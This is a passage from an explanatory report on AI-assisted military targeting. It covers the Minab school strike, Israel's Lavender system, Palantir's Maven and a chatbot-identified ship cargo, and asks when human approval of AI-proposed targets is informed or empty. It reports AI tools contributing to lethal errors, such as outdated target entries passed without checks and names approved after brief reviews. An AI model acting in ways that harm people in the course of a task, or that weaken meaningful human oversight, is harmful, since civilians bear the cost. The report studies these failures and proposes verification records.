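The Pentagon does not appear to have published its findings on the Iran school strike. Lawmakers say that the officer in charge submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no updates to announce". Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force the report's release.

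A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as the laws of war require, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission's conclusions don't depend on whether AI was involved. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

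The evidence in this case is strong on the strike itself, because weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, and satellite images show a school. It is moderately good on the outdated entry and the analyst's lost note, which several officials have described. It is weakest on how much anyone relied on AI, and it can't show how much that reliance contributed to the deaths.

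### Approval without verification

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). In March, Defense One (2026) had drawn a similar conclusion from Minab, writing that Maven allows targeting to move faster than people can validate the steps.

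The Pentagon maintains that people select every target. Its policy requires this, and Hegseth has told senators that humans make the decisions. This responds to the fear that a machine will choose its own victims, but not to the witnesses' concern that a person can approve a target nobody has verified. The accounts of Minab suggest that this happened there.

A stronger argument for officials is that AI could do some of the verifying. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Suppose five of 1,000 entries are out of date, and the software flags four of them along with 50 sound ones. At 20 minutes each, analysts could check all 54 in 18 hours, instead of spending 333 hours on the whole list.

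In this example, the software would still miss one outdated entry, which would now look safer because the software had passed it. Users who once assumed that Maven checked for old data would have more reason to do so. They would need to know how many planted errors the new function misses, and a unit would still have to check a random sample of the targets it doesn't flag.

### What made approval informed or empty

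The three cases differ most in where the missing knowledge was.

| | Chinese ship | Lavender | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approver saw | A standard intelligence report | A name on a list, for about 20 seconds in one officer's account | Apparently an entry for a military site |
| What they did not know | A chatbot had identified the cargo | Which names were wrong | The building was a school, and Maven did not check for outdated entries |
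| Who knew | The analyst knew the method, but not the error | Reportedly nobody, though those in charge knew the average | An analyst had recorded the change in 2019 |
| Would it have changed the decision? | Yes, officials stopped the operation | For a man known to be wrongly listed, it should have; knowing the average did not | Almost certainly |
| Evidence | Moderate on the sequence, weak on details | Moderate on short reviews, weak on the error rate | Strong on the strike, weak on the role of AI |

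Approval was uninformed when the approver could see only what the system or the report presented. More time would not have helped much. A commander who spent 14 minutes on the Minab entry instead of 86 seconds, but looked only at the entry, would still have seen the same wrong classification. The closer look at the ship worked because officials checked the evidence about the cargo itself, not just the report. For Minab, the equivalent evidence was a recent picture of the building, and for a man on Lavender's list it was intelligence that the software had not used to put him there.

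The approver must also be willing and able to say no. US officials called off the boarding with aircraft already in the air. The officers who described Lavender spoke of constant pressure for more targets, which makes it personally risky to reject a name. Planners in the Iran campaign had to find enough targets to paralyse the enemy on the first day.

A force could show whether each approval was informed by recording what evidence the reviewer examined outside the system, how old it was, and who last confirmed it and when. For the Chinese ship, the record might have shown that the reviewer examined no outside evidence, and someone could have checked the manifest before the aircraft took off. For the school, the date of the last confirmation would have shown that the evidence might be out of date.
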